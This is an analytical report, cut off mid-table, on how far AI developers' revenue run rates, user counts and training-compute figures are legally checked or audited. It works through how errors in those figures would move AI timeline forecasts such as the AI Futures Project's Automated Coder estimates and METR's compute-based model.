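American law bans fraud in the sale of shares in any company, private or public, which allowed prosecutors to charge the founders of HeadSpin and Nate. An investor who sues a private company over a figure in a press release normally has to prove that the figure was false and important, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the investor relied on it and lost money. Someone who used the figure in a forecast but bought no shares has no claim under these rules.

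A company is even less responsible for a leaked figure. Outlook Business, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic gave its $65 billion run rate to investors in a regular update, and people familiar with the figure then passed it on. If the update was false, Anthropic could be liable to the investors who received it. But Anthropic didn't publish the news story, and a company usually has no duty to correct a report it didn't cause. If an investor calculated the number from other figures, Anthropic may not be liable for it at all.

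Statements in an S-1 carry the most legal liability. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue over a material false statement or omission without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and usually without proving that they read the statement. The directors and underwriters are also liable unless they show they investigated with reasonable care. The auditors are liable for the accounts they audited, but not for interim figures they only reviewed.

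This liability covers a run rate in the prospectus as well as audited revenue, so Anthropic had good reason to be careful with the $81 billion figure. But the liability begins only when the registration takes effect. Until then the prospectus is preliminary, and Anthropic states on the cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

Federal law also protects many forecasts by listed companies from private lawsuits, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering. This helps explain why Anthropic's filing includes no revenue forecast, as Ehsan (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. Revenue projections reach the public mostly through leaks from private meetings, where the fewest people can hold the company accountable for them.

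### Who sees training compute?

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed reporting rules for training compute. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations in training a model, or of learning that it will. Developers of general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones, must also keep technical documents that state the training compute and the energy used. The Commission's AI Office can request these documents and fine a company that supplies false information.

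The Act also helps define which operations count. Its total includes work that improves a model before release, such as the main training run, later fine-tuning and the creation of artificial training data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate the total from their hardware or from the model's size and training data, with a target error of no more than 30%. Outsiders use the same two methods. A figure defined this way would be far more useful than most outside estimates.

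The public doesn't get that number, however, because developers have to publish a summary of their training data but not their training compute. The Commission is supposed to publish a list of models that pose systemic risk, which would usually reveal that a model passed 10^25 operations, but not by how much.

American rules reveal less. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above the same threshold to publish reports on new models and tell a state agency about serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, is similar. Neither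 law requires developers to publish their training compute, so a forecaster learns at most that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The EU requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each site's power capacity and energy use every year, but it publishes only totals for groups of sites.

### Could an auditor check compute or users?

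No assurance standard deals specifically with AI training compute or chatbot users. But under the general international standard ISAE 3000 and its American equivalents, an accountant can examine almost any claim, including a count of users or chips, if there are suitable criteria to measure it against. A company could already hire an accounting firm to check its weekly users against a published definition.

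Agreeing on the criteria is harder than checking a figure against them. If OpenAI defined a user as any browser that visited, an accountant could confirm that it had applied the definition correctly, but the total would still overstate the number of people. Two companies with different definitions could both get clean reports. Financial auditors avoid much of this problem because a public standard defines revenue, although deciding whether to report it gross or net still takes judgment.

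The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a legal standard for user counts. Online platforms and search engines must publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months, counting people instead of accounts and leaving out automated visits where they can. Services that the Commission designates as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance. The law shows that an auditor can check a user count once a regulator has defined it, but the published counts cover only the EU, and OpenAI's have covered only ChatGPT's search feature, not the whole product.

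Training compute would be harder to audit because developers want to hide the details of their models. Researchers are working on ways to prove facts about a model without revealing it. Anthropic released one such prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. It uses cryptography to verify that a particular model produced an output. Sacra notes that Anthropic calls it intermediate research and has no plans to deploy it. FlashProve also doesn't measure how much compute a company used to train the model.

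The table sets out the checks for each kind of figure under American rules, except where it names another law.

| Figure | Rule | Who checks it | Level of assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue and compute spending, listed company | GAAP and SEC rules | auditor | high (audit) |
| Annual revenue, private company | usually a contract with investors or lenders | auditor, if the company hires one | high, but the public rarely sees the accounts |
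| Quarterly revenue, listed company | GAAP and AS 4105 | accountants, through a review | limited |
| Adjusted profit | SEC rules on non-GAAP measures | SEC staff may ask questions | none from auditors; audited under IFRS 18 from 2027 |
| Run rate in an S-1 | SEC guidance of 2020 | SEC staff; accountants may check the arithmetic privately | none that the public can see |
| Run rate in a private company's press release or a leak | laws against fraud | nobody routinely | none |
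| User count in an SEC filing | SEC guidance of 2020 | SEC staff may ask questions | none |
| Monthly users in the EU, very large services | Digital Services Act | independent auditor | audit of compliance |
| Compute commitments in dollars | GAAP, in the notes to the accounts | auditor, for commitments at year-end | high at year-end, at most limited in between |
| Gigawatts and numbers of chips | SEC guidance of 2020, if in a filing | outside researchers | none |
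| Training compute | EU AI Act | the AI Office, on request | none that the public can see |

The figures with the strongest assurance are not necessarily the best evidence of capability. Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. An auditor could confirm the lower revenue, but the price cuts did not make the models less capable. Anthropic made a much more direct statement about capability in its November filing, where it wrote that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", as Rijo reports. Anthropic can be liable if that statement is misleading, but no auditor tests it.

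## Does rising revenue show that AI systems are more capable?

Even a perfectly accurate revenue figure measures only sales, and a company can sell more without improving its product. For an AI developer, revenue is roughly the product of three quantities:

revenue = number of users × use per user × price per unit of use

The number of users grows when a company advertises, enters a new country or puts its chatbot inside an app that people already have. Usage per person grows as people form habits, or when agents reread their own work at every step. A company can raise the average price by ending discounts or tightening the limits on its free plan so that more people subscribe. These changes multiply, so if a developer gained 30% more users, each user used its models 30% more and the average price rose 10%, revenue would rise 86% even if the models stayed the same.

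More hardware can also raise revenue, as the matching growth of OpenAI's capacity and revenue suggests. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A developer that expanded that fast and sold all its capacity at a constant price would have more than quadrupled its revenue without a better model.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough breakdown for 2026, if its counts of paying users in February and December cover the same groups:

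| | February 2026 | End of November 2026 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 900 million | 1.2 billion | 1.33 |
| Share of them who pay | 6.6% | 8.3% | 1.27 |
| Run rate per paying user | $424 | $500 | 1.18 |
| Total run rate | $25 billion | $50 billion | 2.0 |

Most of the doubling came from more paying users. The factor for revenue per user is probably too high, because the run rate also includes advertising and sales to developers, who don't appear in the user count. Better models may have persuaded people to subscribe, but so may tighter limits on the free plan, and the breakdown can't separate the two. Nobody can do the same calculation for Anthropic without a user count.

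Higher prices for the same product probably don't explain the industry's growth. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, presumably for a fixed level of ability. A customer whose needs hadn't changed could therefore have cut its bill by more than 90% within a year. Total spending rose anyway, so customers must have used far more AI, moved to better and more expensive models, or both.

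### The case for revenue as evidence

Customers pay for AI because they expect it to be useful, and they can stop paying when it isn't. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, lack this safeguard. Epoch AI uses "benchmaxxing" to describe developers pursuing high scores while their models lag at the skills the tests are supposed to measure. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares such models to a high school student taught to the SAT. It is much harder to train a model to win repeat business from thousands of companies without making it useful to them.

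You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, base their case on the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic. They use the combined figure because Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI, so some of its growth may have been revenue that OpenAI lost. The last row below adds Anthropic's $81 billion for October to OpenAI's roughly $50 billion.

| Date | Combined run rate | Growth since the previous row, as a yearly factor |
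|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | $2.1 billion | |
| Start of 2025 | $6.5 billion | 3.1 |
| Start of 2026 | $30 billion | 4.7 |
| August 2026 | $105 billion | 7.5 |
| End of October 2026 | about $131 billion | 2.4 to 2.9 |

Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue almost never double it in a year. These two companies' combined revenue more than tripled in under eight months, from a base of $30 billion. You and Bye conclude that AI has become substantially more useful within several months. They also noted that growth might already be slowing during 2026, and the October figures suggest they were right.

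Competition can still affect the two companies' combined revenue, because Anthropic counts partner sales gross (everything the customer pays) and OpenAI counts them net (only its own share). Suppose a customer who spent $100 on OpenAI's models through Azure switched to Claude through Amazon. Under the old Azure arrangement, OpenAI's revenue would fall by $20 and Anthropic's would rise by $100, so the combined figure would grow by $80 although the customer spent the same amount. Such switching could explain a few billion dollars of the increase, but not $75 billion.

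### Progress or diffusion?

You and Bye are less sure what the growth implies for the future, because revenue can rise when models improve or when more people adopt them. If AI stopped improving tomorrow, they expect revenue would keep growing for a while as more people adopted existing models.

Adoption of a new technology usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. The disagreement is over whether AI has one such curve or several. If each new level of ability opens up new uses, it starts a new curve, and revenue can keep climbing for as long as progress continues. If AI as a whole has a single curve, revenue growth will slow as the market fills up, even if the models keep improving.

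The history so far fits the first picture slightly better. OpenAI's revenue was $28 million in 2022, when GPT-3 was a niche product. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised it to a run rate of $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye suggest that the 2026 surge may be a second such episode, which began when coding agents crossed a threshold around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

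Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes how small improvements could produce such a threshold. An agent works through a long chain of steps, and a mistake at any one of them can ruin the result. Once mistakes became rare enough, programmers could hand over a well-specified task faster than they could do it themselves. If an agent can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing n steps is its success rate per step raised to the power n:

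| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.5% | 78% |

A programmer who delegates tasks to an AI system only if it succeeds at least 99% of the time would buy nothing until the success rate rose from 98% to 99%, and then would buy a great deal. Revenue can therefore jump after a small gain in ability, and it can stay flat through a larger gain that doesn't cross such a threshold.

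The timing supports this account, since Anthropic's run rate more than tripled between the end of 2025 and early April. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst calls Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the biggest catalyst for the growth. Claude Code's run rate passed $2.5 billion in February, about 18% of Anthropic's total at the time. That share excludes what other companies pay to use Claude in their own coding tools. But Wiblin adds that Claude Cowork, a later product, brought agents to millions more people, so part of the surge came from packaging the technology for a wider audience.

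Customers also didn't stay with Opus 4.5, the model that started the boom. In the card-payment data that Willison (2026) quotes, it received only 0.7% of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026, far less than the newer Opus 4.8. This counts slightly against pure diffusion, in which customers would have been content with Opus 4.5, but even content customers have no reason to keep an old version if the new one costs about the same.

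### Are customers paying a real price?

One objection is that developers sell AI too cheaply, so revenue reflects investors' subsidies. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* describes AI usage as "still partially subsidized". OpenAI's losses seem to support this objection. Landymore reports an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when revenue was about $10 billion, so OpenAI spent about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue.

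Operating losses include research and training, which a company pays for whether or not it serves another customer. A better test of whether a company subsidizes its customers is whether its prices cover the cost of answering their requests. According to Wiblin, Anthropic's margin over that cost rose from 38% to more than 70% in the year to May 2026. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter. The two figures probably include different costs, but on either one Anthropic charged far more than it spent serving its customers. OpenAI has published no comparable figure, and some subscribers at both companies may still use more than they pay for.

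A subsidy can also either raise or lower revenue. A developer that halves its price increases its revenue only if customers more than double their use. Even customers who pay less than the product costs to provide expect it to be worth at least what they pay, so their payments are still evidence that it is useful.

Expectations can be wrong, however. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI found that "the value didn't arrive". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' worries about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far." The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026) mentions reports that customers were cutting their AI bills. First-year spending partly reflects curiosity and pressure from managers, so renewals are better evidence of usefulness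 than new contracts. Anthropic's revenue kept growing for months after these complaints, which suggests that cuts by some customers were smaller than increases by others.

### Circular deals and large customers

Another objection is that some of the money returns to the investors who provided it. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which has promised each of them more than $110 billion for computing power. When Anthropic uses an investor's money to buy chips from that investor, the investor's revenue rises, not Anthropic's. Anthropic's revenue is inflated only if its suppliers or investors also buy Claude, and buy more than they need.

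Anthropic's spending shows how large this effect might be. If its suppliers had bought Claude with a tenth of what it paid them for computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, their purchases would have made up just under $1 billion, or about 6%, of its revenue that quarter.

Nolan reports from Anthropic's S-1 that its five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue, or $8.3 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That is far more than the top five's share, so Anthropic must mostly be counting the businesses that buy through the marketplaces as its customers, rather than the cloud providers.

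The most pessimistic assumption is that all five were suppliers or investors and that none of their purchases reflected real demand. The table excludes their share of revenue and another 7% of all revenue, the top of Anthropic's own estimate of the share from customers who broke its usage rules.

| Revenue counted | January to September 2026 | Compared with all revenue in the same months of 2025 |
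|---|---|---|
| All revenue | $33.2 billion | 13 times |
| Without the top five customers | $24.9 billion | 9.8 times |
| Also without customers who broke the rules | $22.6 billion | 8.9 times |

Even then, revenue grew almost ninefold, so large circular customers can't explain most of the growth. The ceiling doesn't cover smaller circular customers, and it would miss purchases that a cloud provider paid for indirectly, for example by giving its customers free credits to spend on Claude. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Microsoft, which sells computing power to Anthropic, cancelled its own staff's Claude Code licences. A company that bought Claude only to support its partner's revenue would have little reason to do that. OpenAI hasn't published the figures needed to calculate a similar ceiling.

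Revenue concentration is a separate risk, because decisions by a few customers could change the total. Anthropic's top five customers each supplied about 5% of revenue on average. If a customer that size had left in October, the company's run rate would still have risen, because it grew 14% that month.

Customers who broke the rules presumably paid because Claude did something useful for them, so their payments are as much evidence of its capabilities as anyone else's.

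### Comparing revenue with measures of ability

Revenue and benchmark scores have both risen for years, but any two rising series look related on a chart. A more demanding test is whether revenue and scores speed up and slow down at the same times.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress sped up at about that time on three of four measures of ability. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

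| Period | Yearly growth factor of combined run rate | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1 | sped up from September |
| 2025 | 4.7 | steady at about 14 points a year |
| January to August 2026 | 7.5 | steady at about 14 points a year |
| August to October 2026 | 2.4 to 2.9 | no sign of a slowdown |

Faster revenue growth in 2025 is consistent with a delayed response to reasoning models. The index's trend did not change to match the revenue surge in early 2026 or the slowdown that followed. The threshold account predicts this, but three changes in revenue growth are too few to establish a pattern. A one-point gain on the index may also be worth more money at some levels than at others.

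Revenue and capability diverged most clearly at OpenAI in the autumn. The company's run rate was flat between the end of September and the end of November. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that its GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index with Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the two models at the top in November.

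Insiders quoted in the press blamed the flat revenue largely on the poor reception of GPT-6.2. That can't explain October's revenue, because OpenAI didn't release the model until 17 November. November's revenue is also a weak test of whether customers value the model, because it was available for only the last two weeks of the month.

Competition in coding may be a better explanation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra a record 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but 164 on the software engineering version, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. The next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar profile. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design, but judged it bad at software engineering. One early tester quoted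 by Forlini still preferred Opus 5.5 for coding.

If so, OpenAI's models improved most at work that brought in less money. One company's revenue can stall while the field advances, because it depends heavily on how the company's models compare with its rivals' at the tasks customers pay for. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose about 8% in October, and all of the increase came from Anthropic.

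Tests of real work should be closer to what customers pay for. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Despite the similar scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, their developers' revenue grew at different rates in October. Anthropic has not published a run rate for any date after Fable 5.2's release, so outsiders can't yet compare its higher score with sales.

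Another test suggests that much of what customers pay for is still help with parts of a job. Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye. In Hong's later test, neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Customers can spend billions on tools that can't replace a worker, so high revenue doesn't imply that AI can do whole jobs.

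Revenue also leaves out the value companies get from using their own AI. Epoch AI excludes this value from its revenue estimates, including any improvement AI summaries make to Google Search. Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of the company's code, according to Wiblin. Using AI internally to speed up AI research, the use that matters most to many forecasts, would produce no sales.

### Slow revenue as an argument for long timelines

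Forecasters have also used revenue to argue that powerful AI is far away. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) wrote that revenue was probably the most reliable trend to extrapolate. He estimated that AI able to do all remote work would generate about $20 trillion a year in revenue, based on the wages of people whose jobs can be done from home. AI revenue was far below that, and he expected its growth to slow, as it had for internet companies. Their revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but by his count it doubled at most twice more, after inflation, in the following 25 years. His median estimate was that full automation of remote work was about 20 years away.

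Revenue has so far grown faster than Erdil expected. In a later conversation published by Epoch AI, he said he had thought leading developers might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years, and that this now seemed likely by 2028 or 2029. Anthropic alone recorded $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Anyone who treated slow revenue growth as evidence for long timelines should treat this faster growth as evidence for shorter ones, though the doubts about diffusion weaken both inferences.

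Erdil's other argument has held up better. He calculated that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, roughly the world's economic output per person. Revenue per chip had not grown since ChatGPT's release, although the models had improved enormously. You and Bye cite an estimate of $175 billion a year for the whole generative AI industry in June 2026. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January and had added others by June, so revenue per chip was still below $11,700 a year.

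By contrast, Wiblin reports that the cost of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although the price of computing power normally falls about 30% a year, so customers were evidently willing to pay more for extra capacity. Average revenue per chip may have stayed low because many chips train models or do other work that earns nothing directly, and because competition lowers prices, which gives customers much of the benefit of better models. Flat revenue per chip is therefore good evidence that developers haven't captured much more value from each chip, but weak evidence that their models haven't become more capable.

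## How do timeline models use these figures, and how far do errors move the dates?

Most methods for turning company figures into dates share the same arithmetic. The forecaster chooses a threshold, works out how many times larger some quantity must become to reach it, and assumes a growth rate. If the quantity has to grow by a factor M, and grows by a factor G each year, the wait is:

years = ln(M) / ln(G)

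An error in today's level changes M, and an error in the trend changes G. Errors in the trend usually do far more damage.

### Extrapolating revenue to the size of the world economy

The simplest calculation comes from You and Bye. In August 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of a little over $100 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the world economy. If that revenue kept tripling every year, it would match today's world economy in about six years. You and Bye call this calculation very naive and use it to argue that either growth slows within six years or AI will have reshaped the economy, not as a forecast. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes a similar method, which extrapolates AI revenue until it makes up most of world output.

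The two run rates are the only company figures in this calculation. The table shows what happens if they are wrong by a factor of 1.4, the ratio between the $70 billion and $50 billion figures that the press reported for OpenAI in autumn 2026.

| Case | Growth needed | Yearly growth assumed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figures are correct | 1,000-fold | 3 | 6.3 |
| Revenue is always overstated by a factor of 1.4 | 1,400-fold | 3 | 6.6 |
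| A switch from net to gross within one year looks like growth | 1,000-fold | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| True growth is only twofold | 1,000-fold | 2 | 10.0 |

A steady overstatement by a factor of 1.4 delays the date by about four months, because an industry that triples every year grows by that factor in that time. The same error would delay the date by three and a half years for a business growing 10% a year.

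If the companies had counted net revenue last year and gross revenue this year, revenue that had actually tripled would appear to have grown 4.2-fold. A forecaster who projected that rate forward would bring the date closer by a year and a half, although the accounting change could happen only once. Measuring growth over a longer period reduces the error. Measured over three years, the same switch raises apparent growth only to 3.4-fold a year and shortens the wait to 5.7 years.

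Uncertainty about growth matters even more, and it remains even if the companies report honestly. Their combined run rate grew at a pace of 2.4 to 2.9 times a year between August and October 2026. If that pace continued, the date would be 6.5 to 7.9 years away.

The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. You and Bye note that a new industry with more than $10 trillion in yearly revenue would already have a dramatic effect, and revenue that triples every year would reach that level in only about four years. Comparing revenue with the size of the world economy is also imprecise, because economic output counts only the value each business adds, while revenue includes what a developer pays other companies for chips and electricity.

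### Setting a threshold for automated coding from revenue

The AI Futures Project uses revenue to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. This milestone is an AI that the leading AI company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose between them for coding work. The group used to set the threshold for this milestone from time horizons, which measure the coding tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) added two other ways to set the threshold, from revenue and from the speed-up that AI gives programmers.

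For the revenue method, the forecasters fit a curve that relates the leading developer's run rate to the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. They then guess how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder, and use the curve to convert that revenue into an index score:

points needed = 15 × log₁₀(revenue at the threshold / revenue now)

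The model converts the score into effective compute and simulates when a developer will reach it. Unlike a simple projection of revenue over time, the simulation can include a slowdown in data center construction or AI speeding up its own development.

Suppose, for illustration, that the threshold is $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's run rate was about $65 billion at the end of July, so revenue would have to grow 15-fold, which corresponds to about 18 points on the index. The AI Futures Project put the index's growth at 15 points a year, so reaching the threshold would take about 14 months.

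The forecasters don't simply project the past, however. They expect revenue growth to slow, and use a current rate of 5 to 7 times a year instead of 10. At 15 points a year, this means that a tenfold rise in revenue takes 18 to 21 points. The choice of growth rate moves the date much more than any accounting correction:

| Source of the growth rate | Yearly factor | Date for $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
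| Anthropic's run rate, December 2025 to July 2026 | 30 | May 2027 |
| Past relation between revenue and the index | 10 | October 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, faster estimate | 7 | December 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, slower estimate | 5 | April 2028 |
| Anthropic's run rate, July to October 2026 | 2.4 | September 2029 |

The growth in the top row partly reflects Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that Anthropic's growth might slow to that of the whole field once it had caught up. Tracking whichever company leads at each date partly avoids this problem. The leader had $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 (OpenAI) and $65 billion at the end of July (Anthropic), which is growth of 6.8 times a year, within the range the forecasters chose.

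This series switches from OpenAI's mostly net revenue to Anthropic's gross revenue. Net accounting would lower Anthropic's figure by about 8%, which at sixfold annual growth delays the date by two and a half weeks. The guess at the revenue threshold matters far more. If an Automated Coder corresponds to $10 trillion instead of $1 trillion, it arrives more than 15 months later, and no company publishes anything that would show which threshold is right.

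The AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a developer uses to serve customers. Its forecasters give more weight to coding speed-up because it is clearer what level of speed-up corresponds to an Automated Coder.

### Extrapolating the coding speed-up

Let U be the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If AI makes no difference, U is 1, so the forecasters track U − 1, the improvement over working without AI, and assume that it doubles at regular intervals. The wait is then:

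months = doubling time × log₂((U at the threshold − 1) / (U now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current speed-up (U) of 2, a five-month doubling time for U − 1, and a threshold of U = 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes U − 1 about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so U would reach the threshold in May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Changed input | Automated Coder arrives |
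|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Speed-up today of 4 | September 2027 |
| Speed-up today of 1.2 | May 2029 |
| Speed-up today of 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 2 months | May 2027 |
| Threshold of 32 | September 2028 |

The speed-up of 4 comes from Anthropic's April 2026 survey of its own staff. The range of 1.04 to 1.2 comes from a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgment that falls between the two sources.

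The two-month doubling time also comes from Anthropic's surveys, in which the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The forecasters lengthened the estimate to about 3.5 months because the later survey covered Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then settled on five months, partly out of deference to other researchers.

The forecasters correctly point out that if staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, the doubling time is unaffected. A steady twofold exaggeration of U − 1 would move the date by only one doubling, or five months. But the two survey figures aren't directly comparable. According to a footnote in the August update, the 1.25 was a median among staff chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, while the 4 was a geometric mean, a type of average that high answers can pull up. If the first survey had produced a comparable figure of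 1.5, the doubling time before any correction would have been 2.7 months instead of 2.

Taken at face value, the two surveys imply a figure that started at 4 in early April and doubled every two months, which would have given Anthropic an Automated Coder by mid-September 2026. That forecast has already failed, since METR found that in October AI still couldn't, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

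Other surveys suggest slower growth. In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months for the gain above 1. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, that doubling time would give a forecast of January 2029. The same respondents reported a median speed-up of 3, so answers depend heavily on whether the question is about speed or value.

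METR had also criticized a survey of model use in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) judged that the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and other problems.

Estimates based on the amount of code written don't rely on people's opinions, but they need other assumptions. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled the speed of research, if each line is as good and as concise as before. AI may well write longer code than people, and Kwa notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

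A more basic objection, from a reader of the August update, is that no speed-up figure by itself shows that a company could do without its engineers, because a tool can make engineers 20 times faster and still be useless without them. The forecasters' full model partly addresses this by simulating how many coding tasks AI can do, but its estimate of when AI can do all of them still depends on the speed-up trend.

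All three ways of setting the threshold gave similar dates, which the forecasters found encouraging. They say they mostly chose their inputs without looking at the results. But the methods share a simulation of future computing power and rely on the same people's judgment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be. Halstead noted that the model's input data on trends such as computing power had not been updated since December 2025.

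The final forecasts combined the methods with each forecaster's own adjustments. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave an 80% chance that it would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. An error of a few months caused by a company's accounting would be very small compared with that range.

Revenue had also influenced the group's forecasts less formally. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The main reason was faster growth in time horizons, but the update also cited Claude Code's revenue.

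### METR's model of computing power

Kwa's own timeline model uses no revenue or user figures. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model at the time. It estimates the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, f, from effective compute:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = v × ln(C × S / E)

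C is computing power, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. The parameter v sets how quickly further progress automates the rest. Kwa assumes computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. He puts software efficiency growth at fivefold a year in January 2026, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year.

In Kwa's model, people do only the tasks that AI can't, so automating a share f of the work speeds up research labor by a factor of 1/(1 − f). He estimated that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which gives a factor of 1.33 to 2. Faster research then improves the software, which automates more tasks.

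A simplified version of Kwa's model, with effective compute growing at a fixed 13-fold a year, shows which inputs matter. Using the middle of Kwa's ranges for f and 1/v, going from 37.5% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow about 2 million-fold. That takes 5.7 years from January 2026, so this version reaches 99% in 2031, somewhat earlier than the 2032 median of Kwa's full simulation.

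| Change to the simplified version | Years to 99% automation |
|---|---|
| None | 5.7 |
| Compute is always overstated twofold | 5.7 |
| Only today's compute is overstated twofold, and E is correct | 5.9 |
| A twofold change of definition makes yearly compute growth look like 5.2 | 4.5 |
| True compute growth is 1.3 a year | 7.8 |
| Fastest automation in Kwa's range (1/v = 1.5) | 3.0 |
| Slowest automation in Kwa's range (1/v = 4.2) | 8.4 |

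A constant twofold error in computing power cancels out because Kwa bases the starting point on the work AI already does rather than a count of chips. A twofold error in today's figure alone would move the date by only about three months.

An error in the growth rate moves the forecast date by one to two years. A forecaster could make this error by counting planned data centers as working ones, or by combining figures that define training compute differently. Kwa's growth rate is consistent with Epoch AI's estimates, which cover many companies and several years, so a change in one company's definition would affect it less than it appears to in the table.

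The speed of automation has the largest effect, and no company reports it. In Kwa's own tests, the dates similarly moved most with the speed of automation, v, and with how quickly software improvements become harder to find. The other parameters had modest effects. Kwa suggests asking laboratory employees about their speed-up to estimate f, which would add self-reported figures to a model that otherwise needs few of them.

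### What METR could check at Anthropic

In November 2026, forecasters got a new kind of company data. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff examined internal records at Anthropic and held about 15 interviews to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

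METR reached its own conclusions, but the underlying data came from Anthropic:

| Input | Where it came from | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
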